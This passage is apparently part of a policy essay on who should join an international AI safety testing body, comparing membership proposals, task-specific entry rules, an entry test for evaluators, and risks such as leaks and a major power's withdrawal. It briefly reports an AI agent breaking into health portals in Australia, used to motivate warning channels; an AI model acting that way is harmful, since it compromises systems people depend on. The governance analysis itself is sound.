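The weakness of this scheme is that countries would become associates for different reasons. A country with a new institute could expect to become a core member once it had hired staff. China would be an associate because core members distrusted its government, and hiring staff wouldn't change that. The scheme applies a competence test to friendly states and a political alignment rule to rivals, and has no procedure for promoting associates to core membership.

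Other designs have similar gaps. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that applicants show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and that members' influence grow with the time, money and skill they contribute. This rewards governments that invest in testing but gives countries no extra say for being badly exposed to AI's harms.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tracks for AI summits. A core group would discuss the governance of advanced AI, and a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Countries could qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, expert talent or regulation. The 16 suggested members include China and India, as well as every member of the Network except Kenya. So a stake rule that counts authority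 and expertise would let China in and move Kenya to the less powerful track.

### Three groups for writing standards

Kristina Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compared groups of countries by how well they could write AI safety standards. She rated each for responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise them), legitimacy and expertise:

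| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul agreement | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The global standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) |

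The global committee belongs to ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations. When Fort wrote, the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers. It typically revises its standards only every five years, and most of its members are general standards bodies without deep knowledge of AI. AI safety institutes could help supply that expertise by advising their national delegations.

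These ratings are Fort's judgements, and she gives reasons for them but no scoring method. Her low rating for the Seoul signatories' legitimacy fits poorly with her own discussion, where she writes that their exclusivity "might slightly decrease" their legitimacy and that the institutes' reputation might raise it among allies. A government also can't use these ratings to decide how much legitimacy to give up for a faster process.

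China now has its AI safety association, and its planned incident channel with the United States is close to the subject Fort thought would suit the two countries. The Network has since published its first joint guidance, 20 months after its first meeting. That is fast compared with ISO, but UK AISI describes the document as support for outside evaluators, which is less than a formal standard.

American priorities have changed too. MeriTalk notes that the US institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. A NIST group is now writing "zero drafts", preliminary standards for testing AI that it will submit to standards bodies led by the private sector. American ideas about testing may therefore reach a wide membership even if the Network stays small.

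Fort suggested that governments use all three groups for different standards, with the safety institutes keeping the work consistent.

### Different rules for four tasks

A testing body could do the same with its own work. Instead of giving each country a rank, it could set an entry rule for each task:

| Task | Who needs to take part | What must stay secret | Rule that fits | How an outsider qualifies |
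|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing measurement methods | Anyone who will use them, including China | Very little, if members leave out techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities | Universal membership | Sends an expert |
| Comparing tests on public models | Evaluators who can run or mark tests, in many languages | Questions until the exercise ends; working jailbreaks | Stake, judged by ability to contribute | Passes a practical test |
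| Examining unreleased models | The developer, its government and a few skilled evaluators | Nearly everything before release | Alignment, plus competence | Passes a security inspection and gets the consent of the developer and its government |
| Sharing dangerous findings and urgent warnings | For details, whoever can fix the problem; for warnings, everyone at risk | How the attack works | Stake, judged by exposure | Names a contact available at all hours and promises to report its own incidents |

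The entry requirement for comparing tests should be hard to bend. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that scores countries, checks whether each one takes part in joint evaluations, has signed joint statements and belongs to a specialist AI safety body. These facts are easy to verify, but requiring existing membership of a specialist body would exclude any country applying to its first one.

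A sample of the work would be a better test. The body could give an applicant 100 model responses that include 20 failures, already identified by experienced evaluators, and ask it to find at least 16. If the applicant's team spots each failure with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

P(pass) = Σ C(20, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 16 to 20

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* failures out of 20. A team that spots 90% of failures passes about 96% of the time. A team that spots 75% passes 41% of the time, and one that spots 60% only 5%. The body would also have to limit false alarms, since a team that marked every response as a failure would find all 20. And it should allow only one attempt a year, because a weak team that kept trying would eventually get lucky.

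The applicant would have to take this test in a language that existing members know, because those members would prepare the answer key. To check the applicant's work in its own language, the body could have a government team and a university team mark the same responses separately.

An entry test is less useful for unreleased models. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to them, and a country that passes every inspection still can't make Anthropic share a model. The body could instead form a small group of evaluators for each model. The United States might accept British and Japanese evaluators for an American model, and China might accept Singaporean ones for a Chinese model. Each group would follow the shared methods and publish what it safely could after the model's release. Political alignment would then determine membership only for the task where secrecy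 matters most.

Sharing dangerous findings requires two messages. If an AI agent is breaking into health portals, as happened in Australia, every health ministry needs to know which systems are at risk and how to protect them. Only the developer and the people repairing the systems need to know exactly how the agent got in. Even a vague warning gives attackers a hint, so the body would sometimes have to wait a few days for a repair before sending one.

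Governments have started to prepare for such warnings. According to ABC Color, participants in November's Paris Call promised to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to study a dedicated way of cooperating on them. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that President Trump's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. If they comply, the US government will have more information to pass on.

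### From observer to full participant

Imagine a country with 60 million people, six government evaluators and no frontier developer. No existing member works in its main language. It has also joined WAICO.

In its first year, the country names a contact and begins to receive warnings. It sends an expert to the meetings on methods, where newcomers can speak immediately and vote after a year. It also observes a joint test of a public model. In the second year, its evaluators mark responses in their own language, but they find only 13 of the 20 failures in the entry test. After training, they find 18 in the third year. The country can now run models itself, lead part of an exercise and publish its findings.

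In the fourth year the country applies to examine unreleased models. Inspectors from three members find that its evaluators share a network with the rest of their ministry, so the government buys the evaluators separate machines, and they pass inspection in the fifth year. An American developer then asks for two of them to help test whether its next model's safeguards work in the country's language.

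Washington still has to agree. If it does, the two evaluators work on the developer's premises and leave their notes there. If it refuses because of WAICO, the country still participates fully in everything the members can decide by themselves, including votes on methods, joint tests and access to warnings. The refusal would hurt, but after the inspection nobody could blame it on poor security.

### Where the design could fail

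A country could get stuck as an observer, as Canada and Belarus have under the Antarctic Treaty. For work on methods and public models, the body could prevent this by deciding on each application within a year and admitting any country that meets the membership test, unless two thirds of members object and give reasons. Members might then have to admit a government they distrust, and might say less in meetings as a result. This safeguard couldn't get China into a test of an American model, so China's lower status for that task could well be permanent.

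The countries that see unreleased models could also come to control the body's other work. They would know the most, and under the 2024 proposal two of them would probably hold permanent seats on the secretariat. Rotating the secretariat would help, but *Safer together*, an article about a report by The Future Society, warns that rotation can cause shifting priorities and lost institutional memory. Of the alternatives it discusses, a permanent office in one country could look biased, and one inside the UN or OECD could be slow and make it harder for companies to share models.

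A more direct safeguard would let any three members together choose one joint test a year. Kenya and two others could then insist on a fraud test even if the larger institutes would rather study hacking. But some of the evaluators' limited time would go to tests that most members consider less important.

Dividing the work reduces leaks but doesn't stop them. If each member who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, the invented figure used earlier, then telling three members instead of 20 cuts the yearly chance of a leak from about 33% to 6%. Information could also escape indirectly. If the British and American evaluators suddenly proposed a new test for attacks on water systems, other members might guess what an unreleased model could do. To make such guesses harder, the body could use separate staff for unreleased models and accept new topics only on fixed dates. The people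 writing the shared methods would then learn more slowly from the most capable models, the ones they most need to learn from.

No safeguard could fully make up for a major power's withdrawal. A formal notice period wouldn't be enough, because a country can restrict access to models without leaving. In September, the White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain while the United States remained in the Network. *Safer together* warns that institutes which rely heavily on each other could be badly harmed if politics ends their cooperation. For each task, the body should therefore have two institutes in different countries that can lead the work, each with copies of the software and questions. This would mean paying for some things twice, and a second copy of sensitive questions would give thieves another target. If the United States left, the body could then keep developing methods,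 testing public models and issuing warnings, but it would probably lose access to unreleased American models.

### One body or several?

If each task has its own members, the tasks may not need to be in the same organisation. The Network could keep testing with its present members, the ISO committee could agree on methods, and the US and China could warn each other through their incident channel. WAICO could add a testing arm if its members wanted one. Mutual recognition could then link the testing bodies.

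Guey and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Cihon and others concluded that dividing AI governance among many institutions, rather than centralizing it in one, has real drawbacks, but that competing forums can experiment and adapt. Separate testing bodies also keep a dispute in one from delaying work in another. In a single body, a dispute over China's membership could hold up a Swahili test that nobody objects to.

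Separate bodies cost more to run and to attend. A government with six evaluators can't send them to four sets of meetings and still get much testing done. If every pair of bodies negotiated its own agreement, four bodies would need six agreements and ten would need 45. A common inspection procedure would avoid this, as in the OECD's system for chemical tests, but the bodies would have to design it together and use comparable methods, so linking them would still require a forum that includes both rivals. Developers might also take their models to the most lenient body, unless the others accepted its data but drew their own conclusions.

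A single body would be better for methods and warnings, because everyone would work from the same definitions and an urgent message could go straight to one list of contacts. It would also help newcomers, because a good record in public tests would count when they applied for more sensitive work. It would add less for unreleased models, since the developer's government would control access either way. The most practical arrangement may be one body with broad membership for methods, public tests and warnings, and small separate groups for unreleased models.

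If governments keep separate bodies, countries that belong to more than one could help connect them. Kenya is a member of the Network and, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, a founder of WAICO. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site, but its list matches the regional totals reported elsewhere. Kenyan evaluators could take the Network's published methods to WAICO in Shanghai and bring back other countries' objections. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" concerned Pax Silica, which Kenya isn't known to have joined. If the Network made a similar demand, Kenya would have to choose between the Network and WAICO.
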